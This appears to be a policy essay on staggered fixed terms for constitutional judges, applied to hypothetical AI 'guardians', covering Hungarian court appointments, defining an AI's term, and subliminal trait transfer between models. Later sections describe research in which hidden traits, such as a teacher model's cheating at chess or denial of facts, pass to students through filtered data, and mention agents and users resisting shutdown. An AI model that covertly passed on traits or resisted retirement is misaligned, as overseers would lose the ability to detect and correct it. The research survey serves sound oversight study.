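Giving each government an equal share of appointments does not give voters equal shares. Uitz reports in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* that Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2026, with 53 per cent of the vote. That gave Tisza the two-thirds majority it needed to choose constitutional judges alone. ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* reported that parliament elected five judges in September, all Tisza's candidates, by 137 votes to 6. The other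 47 per cent of voters had no share in the choice. A voter who is on the losing side in every election never has a share, however regular the timetable. Germany's two-thirds rule does better by this standard, as long as no party wins two-thirds of the seats.

Cohorts of people born at about the same time do not get equal shares either. A large cohort can dominate elections for decades, while a small one between two large ones may never get its way. A timetable can equalise only the number of vacancies in people's lifetimes. The Brennan Center calculates that a 30-year-old in 2023 had seen ten new justices join the Court, half as many as a 30-year-old sixty years earlier. With a vacancy every two years, every 30-year-old would have seen fifteen.

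Young voters would still have to wait years before presidents elected in their voting lifetimes had appointed a majority of the court. If the eighteen-year timetable is fully running, someone who turns 18 in 2029 can first vote for president in 2032, and the winner appoints justices in 2033 and 2035. That voter will be 30 in 2041, when the fifth of the nine justices is appointed by a president elected since the voter turned 18.

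The electoral term is thus a convenient unit, and it supports only the modest claim that voters in one election should not have less influence than voters in another just because no justice happened to die or retire.

### A majority that keeps winning

Suppose a party wins five presidential elections in a row on a programme of removing a minority's constitutional rights. The eighteen-year timetable is fully running, with appointments in the first and third years of each presidential term. The Senate confirms every nominee, and justices vote as the party that chose them would wish. The minority's protection then depends on how many sitting justices already accept the programme. If every justice who leaves is an opponent of it, the party wins control as follows:

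| Justices who accept the programme at the start | Party's year in office when it gains a majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 |

The minority could lose its rights within a year or keep them for as long as two full presidential terms, depending on whom earlier majorities appointed. The timetable therefore does not guarantee the delay that is supposed to answer Hamilton.

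Even the longest delay postpones the minority's loss of rights without shortening it. If the party starts with no sympathetic justices, it controls the Court from its ninth year in office. By the time it leaves office after its twentieth year, it has chosen all nine justices, and its opponents need until year 29 to appoint five. The minority therefore loses its rights for twenty years, as long as the party was in power.

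Life tenure might help the minority more than fixed terms would. At the present pace of one vacancy every 35 months, a party in power would wait over fourteen years for five vacancies, and justices hostile to it could try to stay longer. But the party's own justices could also stay longer after it lost power, and its opponents would not know by what date to expect a majority on the court.

The outcome is troubling under either system because the party has not amended the constitution through Hamilton's "solemn and authoritative act." If it wins often enough, it can get the same effect through judges who interpret the right out of existence.

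Requiring a two-thirds vote to elect judges protects a minority only while no single party can meet that threshold, and it did little to restrain Fidesz in Hungary. László Detre writes in Verfassungsblog's *Restoring Constitutional Justice in Hungary* (2026) that Fidesz had nominated and elected eleven of the fifteen constitutional judges in office in May 2026 without any other party's support. The other four dated from 2016, when Fidesz briefly lacked two-thirds and had to make a deal with an opposition party.

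### A right that one generation rejects

In the opposite case, every political generation except one supports a right. Under staggered terms, a dissenting majority that holds the presidency for four years appoints two justices, and the right survives seven to two. If it holds the presidency for eight years, it appoints four, and the right survives five to four. Under life tenure, a dissenting president with as many vacancies as Harding could fill four seats in just over two years.

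The outcome would be different if the dissenting majority held the presidency for twelve years. It makes its fifth appointment in year 9, and the Court overturns the right. Supporters of the right regain the presidency in year 13, but the next three justices to leave had voted to keep it. The dissenters' appointees start leaving in year 19 and lose their majority in year 21. The right is therefore lost for twelve years, including eight in which the government wants to restore it.

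This assumes that the appointees of all the other majorities support the right. If two of those appointees had doubts, a four-year government could replace two supporters and leave the right with five votes, and an eight-year government could replace enough supporters to overturn it.

A staggered court therefore resists a brief change of opinion and gives way to a lasting one, which is roughly what Dahl observed under life tenure. This works well for disputes where lasting support is some evidence that people have thought the question through. It works much less well for minority rights, because a prejudice can last twenty years. Equal shares also limit the influence of a generation that is right when all the others are wrong.

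Equal shares are useful mainly for dividing appointments among majorities that all accept some limits. Those limits have to come from elsewhere, such as a constitution that is hard to amend and judges who take its text and their predecessors' rulings seriously.

### The founders' extra share

The people who write a constitution and its timetable have influence in every later term. They choose the words that judges interpret, and they decide how many judges there will be, how long they serve, who appoints them and how hard all of this is to change. Even if every president appointed two justices, all the justices would be applying a text that mostly dates from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. This advantage is separate from any extra influence that early presidents get during the transition to fixed terms.

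Madison defends unequal shares in his letter, arguing that later generations inherit a working government as well as its restrictions and have no complaint if the benefits exceed the burdens. His appeal to tacit consent is weaker here, because thirteen of the fifty states can block an amendment to the US Constitution, so a rule can stay in force even when most people openly object to it. Jefferson's point that the power to repeal a rule is no substitute for having it expire therefore applies fully.

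Making the charter easier to change does not remove the advantage, because whoever changes the charter next can take the advantage for themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) reports that in 2013 Fidesz abolished the retirement age for Hungary's constitutional judges to keep five judges it preferred. Three judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt, were due to serve until 2037. Then Tisza won its own two-thirds majority, and bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era* (2026) reports that it adopted sweeping constitutional changes on 13 July 2026.

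The changes restored the age limit of 70. Polt and three other judges left on 1 September, and future judges will serve nine years instead of twelve, according to Kovács's *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt* (2026). Tisza had already put one judge on the court in July, in a hurried election that critics compared to the methods of former prime minister Viktor Orbán, according to HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026). Parliament elected five more in September, so the party filled six of the fifteen seats in about seven weeks.

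Tisza had a reasonable case for undoing a rule change that Fidesz had made for its own benefit. But Human Rights Watch objected that the government gave the public only five days to comment and was forcing out the court's president without due process. Before the amendment, Detre had warned on Verfassungsblog that bringing back the age limit to create vacancies might not meet European standards. He preferred that the government and opposition choose a new court together, through equal nominations or a four-fifths vote, and stagger the seats, probably by drawing lots. That would have denied Tisza most of its advantage in choosing the first judges, though it would still have written the rules.

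Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a long-lived institution that would change only through sources of change its designers endorsed. It has the same inequality, because the first generation chooses those sources. Of these arrangements, only Jefferson's rule, under which the whole constitution would lapse every nineteen years, would give every generation a turn as founders. But each lapse would bring back the factions and the risk of an interregnum that Madison feared.

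## What a fixed term would mean for an AI model

The argument's fourth premise depends on an AI version being able to have a term. A name and two dates are enough to define a judge's term, because the same person joins and leaves the court, however much their opinions change. The operator of an AI guardian can replace one part of it and keep the rest, so a law would have to define which part serves the term.

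### Weights, specification or seat

The most exact choice is to apply the term to the model's weights. A computer can reduce a file of any size to a short code, called a hash, that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the state recorded the hash on the day of appointment, an inspector could check ten years later whether the same weights were still in use.

The fixed term could instead apply to the specification. The majority of the day would choose a text, and the operator could train newer models to follow it until the term ended. But a text limits a guardian only if the model follows it and nobody rewrites it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its published specification a constitution. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an online essay, objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces the document and "can rewrite it tomorrow". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*,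 a California Law Review article, adds that by Anthropic's own account the document does not fully fit some of its specialised models. A specification could therefore have years left in its term while the model in service followed something else.

France can make a replacement judge serve out the remainder of a term because the term's dates are attached to the seat. But if an AI guardian's term were attached only to its seat, the operator could put a dozen different models in that seat over eighteen years without anyone making an appointment.

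The right choice depends on what the system is for. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has helped design a small community AI called a Kami. Tang has explained that its memory, identity and list of sources stay with the people it serves, while the language models behind it can be replaced. That suits a local archive, where the records matter most, but in a guardian the replaceable model would be the part that interprets the constitution.

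It is probably best to attach the term's dates to the guardian's seat and to appoint a specific model version to that seat, together with everything else that affects its rulings.

### Changes in the middle of a term

Retraining is easy to detect because it changes the weights, and therefore the hash. Other changes leave the hash the same. For example, a deployed model normally receives standing instructions before it reads anything from a user. If an official added a sentence telling the guardian to give great weight to the government's view of public safety, the weights would not change, but the guardian might decide close cases about police powers differently.

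A software update can have a similar effect. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text, and operators who want consistent answers set it low. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. A court that relied on the setting would lose it when it moved to that version.

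Suppliers also replace whole models. The tracking page *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* records that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard deployments of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before retiring them. Automatic upgrades are convenient for a company with an office chatbot, but if the model were a guardian, the supplier would be appointing its successor.

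The law must therefore say which changes count as a new appointment. Aviation has such a rule in DO-330, a standard for the tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a tool must be requalified after a change that affects how its outputs bear on the certification objectives. To avoid requalification, the applicant must prove that a change has no such effect. The paper finds that AI governance documents have no comparable rule and are in effect valid forever.

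Anyone who wanted to change a guardian could be required to show that the change did not alter its rulings, by running the old and new systems on the same sealed set of cases. Each new version should always be compared with the system as first appointed, because if the law allowed a one per cent difference from the previous update, twenty updates could alter up to a fifth of the rulings. The guardian's library of statutes and judgments would need separate treatment because it has to grow. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* suggests evaluating a system again once its document collection has changed by more than a set amount.

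A change that failed the test would end the version's term early. The French rule looks safest here, because a government that forced an update would gain only the rest of that term. The power to end a term also needs limits. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes treating permission to run a high-risk system as a continuing state, which regulators can suspend or revoke if the system changes beyond its approved scope. That would suit a guardian. But the proposal also lets regulators revoke permission when they update their policy thresholds, and a government could use this to dismiss a guardian whose rulings it disliked.

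None of these rules helps if somebody can alter the system unnoticed. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, makes this point about AI systems that run buildings, and proposes keeping their rules as code with a record of every amendment. Some rules are harder to change than others. In Ghoroghi's example, the tenants' AI agent can raise the normal limit of 26 degrees by one degree if it logs its consent. Changing the absolute limit of 28 degrees requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature. The law governing a guardian could similarly allow a harmless security patch with a log entry, but require a new appointment if the guardian's instructions change.

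The keeper of the log should not answer to anyone the guardian restrains. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, gives the example of the Oversight Board that Facebook set up in 2020 to review its content decisions. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Stanger concludes that a company that sets up its own overseer keeps control of the overseer's remit and lifespan. A developer or ministry that hosted a guardian's weights would have much the same power.

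### Why one guardian cannot be staggered

Terms can't be staggered with a single seat, because it has only one vacancy per term. If one guardian served an eighteen-year term, a four-year government's even share would be 4/18 of a seat, but the seat can't be divided. One government in every four or five would choose the guardian, and the others would have no say. A four-year term would give every government a turn, but each would then control the entire body that is supposed to restrain it.

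Dividing a single guardian's specification among governments would not solve this. If each government wrote one-ninth of it, the one that wrote the part on criminal procedure would have sole control of that subject, and a later government could undercut that part with a broadly worded clause elsewhere.

So staggering needs several versions in service at once, each with one vote and its own retirement date. The versions must differ, because nine copies of one model would agree on most questions, and whoever chose that model would in effect have nine votes. Even different versions may not be fully independent if they come from one developer or lineage. The extra computing is a minor expense. Germany's constitutional court receives only a few thousand complaints a year, far fewer than the number of requests a large commercial AI service handles in a day.

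### The political clock and the commercial clock

A government that serves *g* years fills *g*/*T* of the seats on a court with *T*-year terms. To keep that share below half, terms must be more than twice as long as the government serves, which means more than eight years for a four-year government and more than sixteen for an eight-year one.

Commercial models retire far sooner. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, although its list shows three months' notice for GPT-4o. Google publishes a similar timetable for its Gemini models. The table counts each model's service from the date in its name, or from the release date for Gemini.

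| Model | Start | Retirement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | Not before 16 October 2026 | At least 16 |

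Parliaments are not used to working at this speed. Italy's took fifteen months to replace one constitutional judge, longer than Claude Opus 4 was in service.

These dates reflect business decisions more than how long a model could last. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public. A state that owned a guardian's weights and ran them for one court would pay much less, and weights do not wear out. OpenAI already lets some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's official shutdown.

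Attackers are a better reason for short terms. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the release of GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, on 7 August 2026 and of GPT-6 Cyber, which lets approved users investigate software vulnerabilities, on 5 November. OpenAI intends these models for defenders, but attackers need the same skill at finding weaknesses. At one new model every ninety days, about seventy would be released during a guardian's eighteen-year term.

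Release dates show how often such tools change, but are only a rough guide to how much they improve. The state could also keep updating the security around a guardian, but it could not repair the weights without making a new version. If a certain style of legal brief reliably pushed a version towards one answer, lawyers could exploit that weakness for the rest of the term.

### How a fixed model falls behind society

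Even a version that nobody attacks can become outdated as society changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, presents a mathematical model of this for personal assistants. Each simulated user has a set of values, and each assistant has an estimate of them. The values that would best suit current conditions drift at a steady speed. At every step, the user's values move part of the way towards those that suit the new conditions, but the assistant pulls them back towards its older estimate.

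The user ends up trailing behind the conditions by a constant distance:

lag = *v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*)

Here *v* is the speed of the drift, *w* is how fast the user learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's influence and λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. With the paper's default values (α = λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the lag is 40*v*, twice what it would be without the assistant. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, the lag is 220*v*. A version with fixed weights and no other way of learning has λ = 0, so the lag grows as long as conditions keep changing.

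Two extensions come closer to a guardian. In one, social conditions respond to what people already believe, as laws and institutions do. The assistants then slow down the whole society, which Tomašev and his co-authors call double stagnation. If institutions respond as fast as people learn, conditions change at half the speed of the outside pressure without assistants and at a third of its speed with them, on the default values.

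The other extension adds a fixed constitution written by the developer. Two groups live in different conditions, which suit values of +1 and −1, and the constitution is set at zero. It pulls both groups' values towards zero, even if the groups never meet. With default settings and a constitutional pull of 0.1 on the assistants, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

A guardian would probably influence people less than an assistant they talk to every day, so these numbers do not apply to guardians. A more serious problem is that the model assumes society is changing in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that holding on to older values may protect people when change is harmful, for example when it erodes human rights. This exception is a large one for constitutional courts, which exist partly to be slow to change. The simulated population also never changes, so the model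 leaves out how one generation replaces the next, which staggered terms are meant to reflect. The model supports replacing versions eventually, but it gives no reason to prefer a term of five years to one of eighteen.

### Proposals for AI systems that expire

Several writers want AI systems to have an expiry date. Tang developed the Kami with Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. On the website of their Civic AI project, they give each Kami a limited purpose, caps on its resources and a sunset, when it shuts down and passes its public duty to a successor. In their example, a flood-relief agent is licensed for six weeks and then gives its maps and institutional records to the housing office.

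They expect resistance to these shutdowns, warn about "zombie agents" that nobody turns off and builders who become attached to their systems, and recommend practising the handover twice a year. The worry is realistic, since users campaigned to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI moved to retire it. One critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that the model's habit of pleasing people had helped produce the campaign. A powerful group might defend a guardian that ruled in its favour just as readily.

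Stanger imagines a county historical society whose Kami retires after three years unless the board votes to renew its charter. Making retirement the default avoids the holdover that troubled Spain. But a guardian with a renewable charter would depend on the people it was meant to restrain. This is a problem even if no version cares about staying in service, because the board would keep the versions whose rulings it liked and let the others retire.

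Other proposals concern ordinary public services. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests a sunset clause for public-sector systems that make decisions about people. Each system would be evaluated after perhaps three years and abolished if the results were poor. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that city contracts include a schedule for re-commissioning, prices for updates and retraining, and conditions for pausing or shutting down the system. Both proposals would let a system that works well continue, whereas a fixed non-renewable term would retire it regardless of performance.

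The nearest proposal to a guardian comes from Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. In an emergency, two bodies could each vote by two-thirds to give a randomly chosen candidate, possibly an AI, power for exactly 72 hours. The holder could not extend that time, rewrite the charter or issue orders that outlast the 72 hours. Everyone who voted for the emergency would lose their institutional roles pending the outcome. Assis models this on the Roman dictatorship, so it covers emergency government rather than constitutional review.

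None of these proposals gives fixed terms to AI guardians of a constitution, and there appears to be no published proposal that does.

### Three possible designs

The following designs are illustrations made for this report. Each has nine seats with one vote per seat, evenly spaced vacancies, and a new government every four years.

| Design | Appointments per government | Oldest model in service | Who gains most from the weakness |
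|---|---|---|---|
| Nine versions, eighteen-year terms | 2 | 18 years | Attackers who study old versions |
| Nine versions, three-year terms | 12 | 3 years | The government of the day |
| Nine specifications, eighteen-year terms, new model every three years | 2 | 3 years | Whoever trains the new models |

Eighteen-year versions copy the American reformers' timetable exactly, so even an eight-year government falls short of a majority.

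The drawback is that the models would be old. A version that retired in December 2026 would have entered service in December 2008, more than eight years before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An attacker would need to influence only five of the nine models, and just before each replacement the five oldest would have served for 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 years. Engineers would have to keep each version running on hardware that did not exist when they built it, and every adjustment would raise the question of whether it was still the same appointee.

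Versions with three-year terms would be much more up to date, though even they would serve almost three times as long as Claude Opus 4 did. A seat would open every four months, so a new government would have appointed a majority of five within twenty months and all nine versions within three years. The guardian could still catch careless drafting or restrain local officials, but a determined national majority would only have to wait until it had appointed enough versions. Nine-year terms are a possible compromise. A government would fill four of the nine seats in four years, though it would fill eight if it stayed in power for eight years.

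The remaining design sets separate terms for specifications and models. Each government chooses two specifications, which stay in force for eighteen years, and a technical office trains a new model on each one every three years. In theory, this keeps the governments' shares equal and the models recent.

Fixed terms would work only if different models read the same specification in the same way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that even people struggle to interpret written rules consistently, and suggests that current AI systems may find it harder. A long-lived specification would also need principles for how its interpretation may change, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* finds it unclear how current methods could instill such principles in models. Revising the text more often would remove some ambiguity, but *Living constitutions* warns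 that a constitution that is too fluid loses its function.

Small differences between successive models would add up. Suppose each new model decides 3 per cent of hard cases differently from the one before. Each specification would have six models over eighteen years, and so five changes of model. If no change reverses an earlier one, the last model agrees with the first in 0.97⁵ of those cases, or about 86 per cent. The majority that chose the specification would have lost part of its share without any vacancy. The operator could run the original model on each new case, but a court that followed its answers would again be using each version for eighteen years.

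The training office would therefore need as much protection from politics as the guardian. During a government's four-year term, the office would produce twelve models, two for new specifications and ten for old ones. A government that controlled the office could influence far more seats through those ten retrainings than through its two appointments.

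## Whether a retired version's influence ends

A term limit divides influence only if influence falls when the term ends. Retired judges stop voting, though later courts may keep following their rulings. A retired AI version would stop voting too, but developers might build its successor from it. The government that appointed the retired version would then keep some influence over a seat that another government has filled.

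This could happen in four ways:

1. The developers start the new version from the old one's weights and train it further.
2. They train the new version on text that the old one wrote.
3. They use the old version to grade the new one's answers during training.
4. The new version treats the old one's rulings as precedent.

Lawyers can read an old ruling, criticise it and ask judges to overrule it, but training can pass on leanings that nobody wrote down. Developers already routinely build models from earlier models. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites documented cases in which models generated over 98 per cent of the data for alignment training.

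### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model, the teacher, to another, the student, through data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first showed it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method:

1. A system prompt (a model's standing instructions) tells the teacher that it loves an animal, such as cats.
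2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune the student, meaning that they train it further, on the answers that remain. The student starts as a copy of the same model but never receives the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often says cats.

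This can happen because the same weights produce a model's numbers and its remarks about animals, so adjusting those weights to imitate the teacher's numbers can also make the student's remarks more like the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this for models with the same starting weights. They showed that a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher on the task that gave the teacher its trait.

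Careful editing of a guardian's training data might not be enough to end a retired version's influence. If an office trains a new version on the old one's tax opinions, after removing everything about abortion, the new version might still pick up the old one's leaning on abortion.

A liking for cats is a simple trait, but a judge's leanings are usually conditional. A judge might side with the police over searches but not over protests. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a conditional rule by fine-tuning a teacher model to answer in French if the question contained a female name and in English otherwise. A student model trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another test, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat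 in 58.3 per cent of games, against 10.9 per cent for the original model.

The students never matched their teachers, and how much transferred depended heavily on the setup. In both tests, the students also learned from their teachers' probabilities for each next piece of text, which contain more information than the text itself.

### Owls over ten generations

A guardian would have many successors, so the later handovers matter more than the first. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten successors. They ran three lineages of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about seven billion parameters.

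Each lineage began with a copy of the model fine-tuned on 90 pairs of questions and answers, in which every answer named the owl. This copy then produced 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter removed any that contained letters. A fresh copy of the original model was fine-tuned on the remaining numbers and then continued number sequences itself, and the cycle repeated up to generation ten. Only the first model in each lineage trained on text about owls.

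They then tested the models on 20 new questions that required choosing an animal, such as which species a podcast should cover. They asked each model in the lineages every question three times, and the original model fifteen times.

| Model | Answers naming the owl | Internal trace of the trait, relative to the lineage's first model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| First model, trained on owl text | 100% | 100% |
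| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 56–58% |

The last column comes from a probe of the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces while the model processes text. Training on owl text shifts these numbers in a certain direction. Vo and colleagues found that direction from the first models of two lineages and measured how far each model in the remaining lineage had moved along it.

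The models gave all these answers under Qwen's default system prompt, which was also present throughout training. With an empty system prompt, the generation-ten models named the owl in none of 180 answers, yet the probe still found the trait on every question. To check that the trait was really there, Vo and colleagues took the shift that separated each generation-ten model from the original and added it to the activations of the original, which had never trained on owls or on the numbers. At the strongest setting they report in the main results, the original named the owl in 18.9 per cent of answers, even with the empty prompt.

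A retired guardian's leaning could therefore show up in tests under one system prompt but not another. The probe would be of limited help to an inspector because it requires the original owl models. It can only look for a trait that somebody already suspects.

The setting was narrow. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because their first models reliably produced usable numbers. Among eight first models that differed only in their random seed, the usable share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. A fourth lineage, whose first model mostly wrote words instead of numbers, did not pass on the trait. The model is small by current standards, and a fondness for owls is very different from a theory of executive power. Ten generations are also too few to show whether the owl answers would disappear or settle at a lasting level.

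### The dispute over training methods

Vo and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change the model. A guardian's developers might instead use full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, so it matters whether subliminal learning occurs without LoRA.

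Nief and colleagues argue that a retired version's influence does end. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It was also sensitive to the system prompt. One set of students named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers with the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without it, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) attribute the peak at middle ranks to using one learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the most. With 25,800 examples from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87 per cent of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student only 3 per cent. Full fine-tuning also transferred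 the preference strongly with 500,000 different examples, but repeating a small set many times did not have the same effect.

Other recent experiments had similar results. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer under full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), student models that learned through full fine-tuning from a teacher with a preference for cats still generated cats more often than the original model did.

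Feng and colleagues have the stronger argument. Nief and colleagues correctly reported that full fine-tuning blocked the effect in their tests, but they used only 10,000 examples per dataset. A guardian's developers would probably use far more, so they could not rely on full fine-tuning for protection.

### How quickly inheritance fades

Suppose each version takes a fraction *h* of its values from its predecessor and the rest from the majority that appoints it. After *k* replacements, the first version's values make up *h*ᵏ of the current version's. If *h* is one half, the first version's share is 12.5 per cent after three replacements.

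| Replacements | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.9 | Owl answers in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% | – |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 21.1% |

According to Gilestro, Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that if offspring were an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare advantage until it was lost.

The owl preference faded much more slowly. It fell by almost half in the first step, but that step also switched the training data from owl text to numbers. Over the next nine steps, each generation kept on average about 90 per cent of the previous one's rate, and the losses shrank. At 90 per cent, halving an influence takes six or seven replacements, which would be more than a century in a seat with eighteen-year terms.

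This comparison is rough because the share of answers that name an owl doesn't measure anyone's values. Also, nobody was training the later models to prefer a different animal, whereas a new majority would be training its version towards its own choices, which might remove the old ones faster.

In the simple model, inheritance spreads a majority's influence over later terms without reducing the total. With eighteen-year terms and *h* at one half, a majority's own choices make up half of its version's values, so it gets nine years' worth of influence during its term instead of eighteen. Through later versions, it gets another four and a half years' worth in the next term, two and a quarter in the one after, and so on, which adds up to the full eighteen in the long run.

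The majority that chooses the first version has more influence because that version has no predecessor. Its total influence is 18/(1 − *h*) years' worth, which is 36 if *h* is one half and 180 if *h* is 0.9. Inheritance therefore delays most governments' influence and multiplies that of the founders, who already have an advantage from writing the constitution and the timetable.

### Starting from the old weights

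The formula assumes that each step loses some of the trait, but a trait can also grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) implanted traits such as flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, then trained each model on its predecessor's outputs. Unlike in the owl lineages, the trait could appear openly in the training text.

When each generation restarted from the original model and learned by imitation, the traits mostly faded or held steady. A trait grew in only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents, and the writing usually got worse in those runs. For example, one model that became increasingly superstitious ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

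The traits grew reliably when each generation continued from its predecessor's weights and learned from preferences. In this training, each new model received pairs of answers and learned to favour the predecessor's answer over the original model's. The traits grew over several generations, while the writing often stayed coherent. Restarting from the original model each time almost always prevented this growth.

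An office that kept training the same weights and rewarded answers in the last version's style could therefore make a retired version more influential over time. A ban on reusing a retired version's weights would be a sensible minimum but not enough, because the preference in the owl lineages survived even though every generation was a fresh copy of the original model.

### Text and grades from an unrelated model

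The next precaution would be to build each version from a different base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on number sequences generated by another model mostly didn't pick up its traits when the two had different base models, which suggested that this kind of transfer requires a shared base model.

Tang and colleagues found that it is not. They trained thousands of students, mostly small models from the Pythia family, and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. For these students, they also measured how much the probability of naming the animal had risen.

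| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect is usually much weaker between models with different origins, though the largest rise between models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the risk in normal use.

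Separate origins did not bring the same benefit when the teacher graded the student's text. Tang and colleagues had students write continuations of ordinary text and adjust towards the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text. The preference still passed on, even though every word the student trained on came from ordinary documents or from the student itself. Teachers from the student's own model were not consistently better at passing it on. In a wider set that included larger models and other families, it passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

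Much of this transfer ran through the teacher's probabilities for animal names. When Tang and colleagues left those names out of the calculation, the effect fell sharply, and it almost disappeared in transfer from one Pythia model to a larger one. A grader that only picks the better of two answers would transmit less information than one that supplies all its probabilities, but selection alone can carry a bias. Feng and colleagues used a model instructed to love owls only to select pairs of existing answers for training, and students trained on those pairs acquired the preference. Their method deliberately looks for the pairs that best fit the owl instruction, so ordinary grading would presumably transmit less of a bias.

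A guardian would write opinions rather than numbers, and ordinary prose can pass political leanings between unrelated models. Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026) used a Qwen model that often denied documented facts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Conmy trained a model from Meta's Llama family on the Qwen model's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the four that a classifier flagged as sensitive about China. The Llama model then denied about 35 per cent of the documented facts in a test, up from about 1 per cent before training.

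Conmy reduced the rate to about 5 per cent by adding 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest model. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a similar pattern. A Gemini model trained on another's answers picked up the other model's tendency to doubt that the year was 2026. Deleting the prompts whose answers mentioned dates made almost no difference, but replacing those answers with ones from other models removed the trait.

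These transfers may not be strictly subliminal, because faint signs of a trait can remain in prose after filtering. Either way, deleting an old version's opinions on a sensitive subject is a poor way to remove its leanings, and a training office would do better to supply different opinions on that subject.

### Precedent

Precedent is the easiest of these influences to accept because everyone can see it. In Sundby and Sherry's simulations, even slight deference to precedent made reversals much rarer. A law could set how much weight each version gives earlier rulings, and a later majority could change that weight.

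If the office includes a retired version's rulings in a new version's training data, the new version may pick up leanings that have nothing to do with the cases decided. Courts have to publish their rulings, so even an independent developer who gathers training text from the web would probably collect some of them.

A partial solution is to keep the guardian's rulings out of training and let each version look them up when it decides a case. Looking up a ruling does not change a model's weights. An old ruling could still persuade the new version, but lawyers could read the same ruling and argue against it.

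### Separate training and its costs

The strongest remedy is to train each version from new starting weights, using text and grades from people or unrelated models. The experiments suggest that this would greatly reduce the inheritance of hidden traits from retired versions, but would not rule it out.

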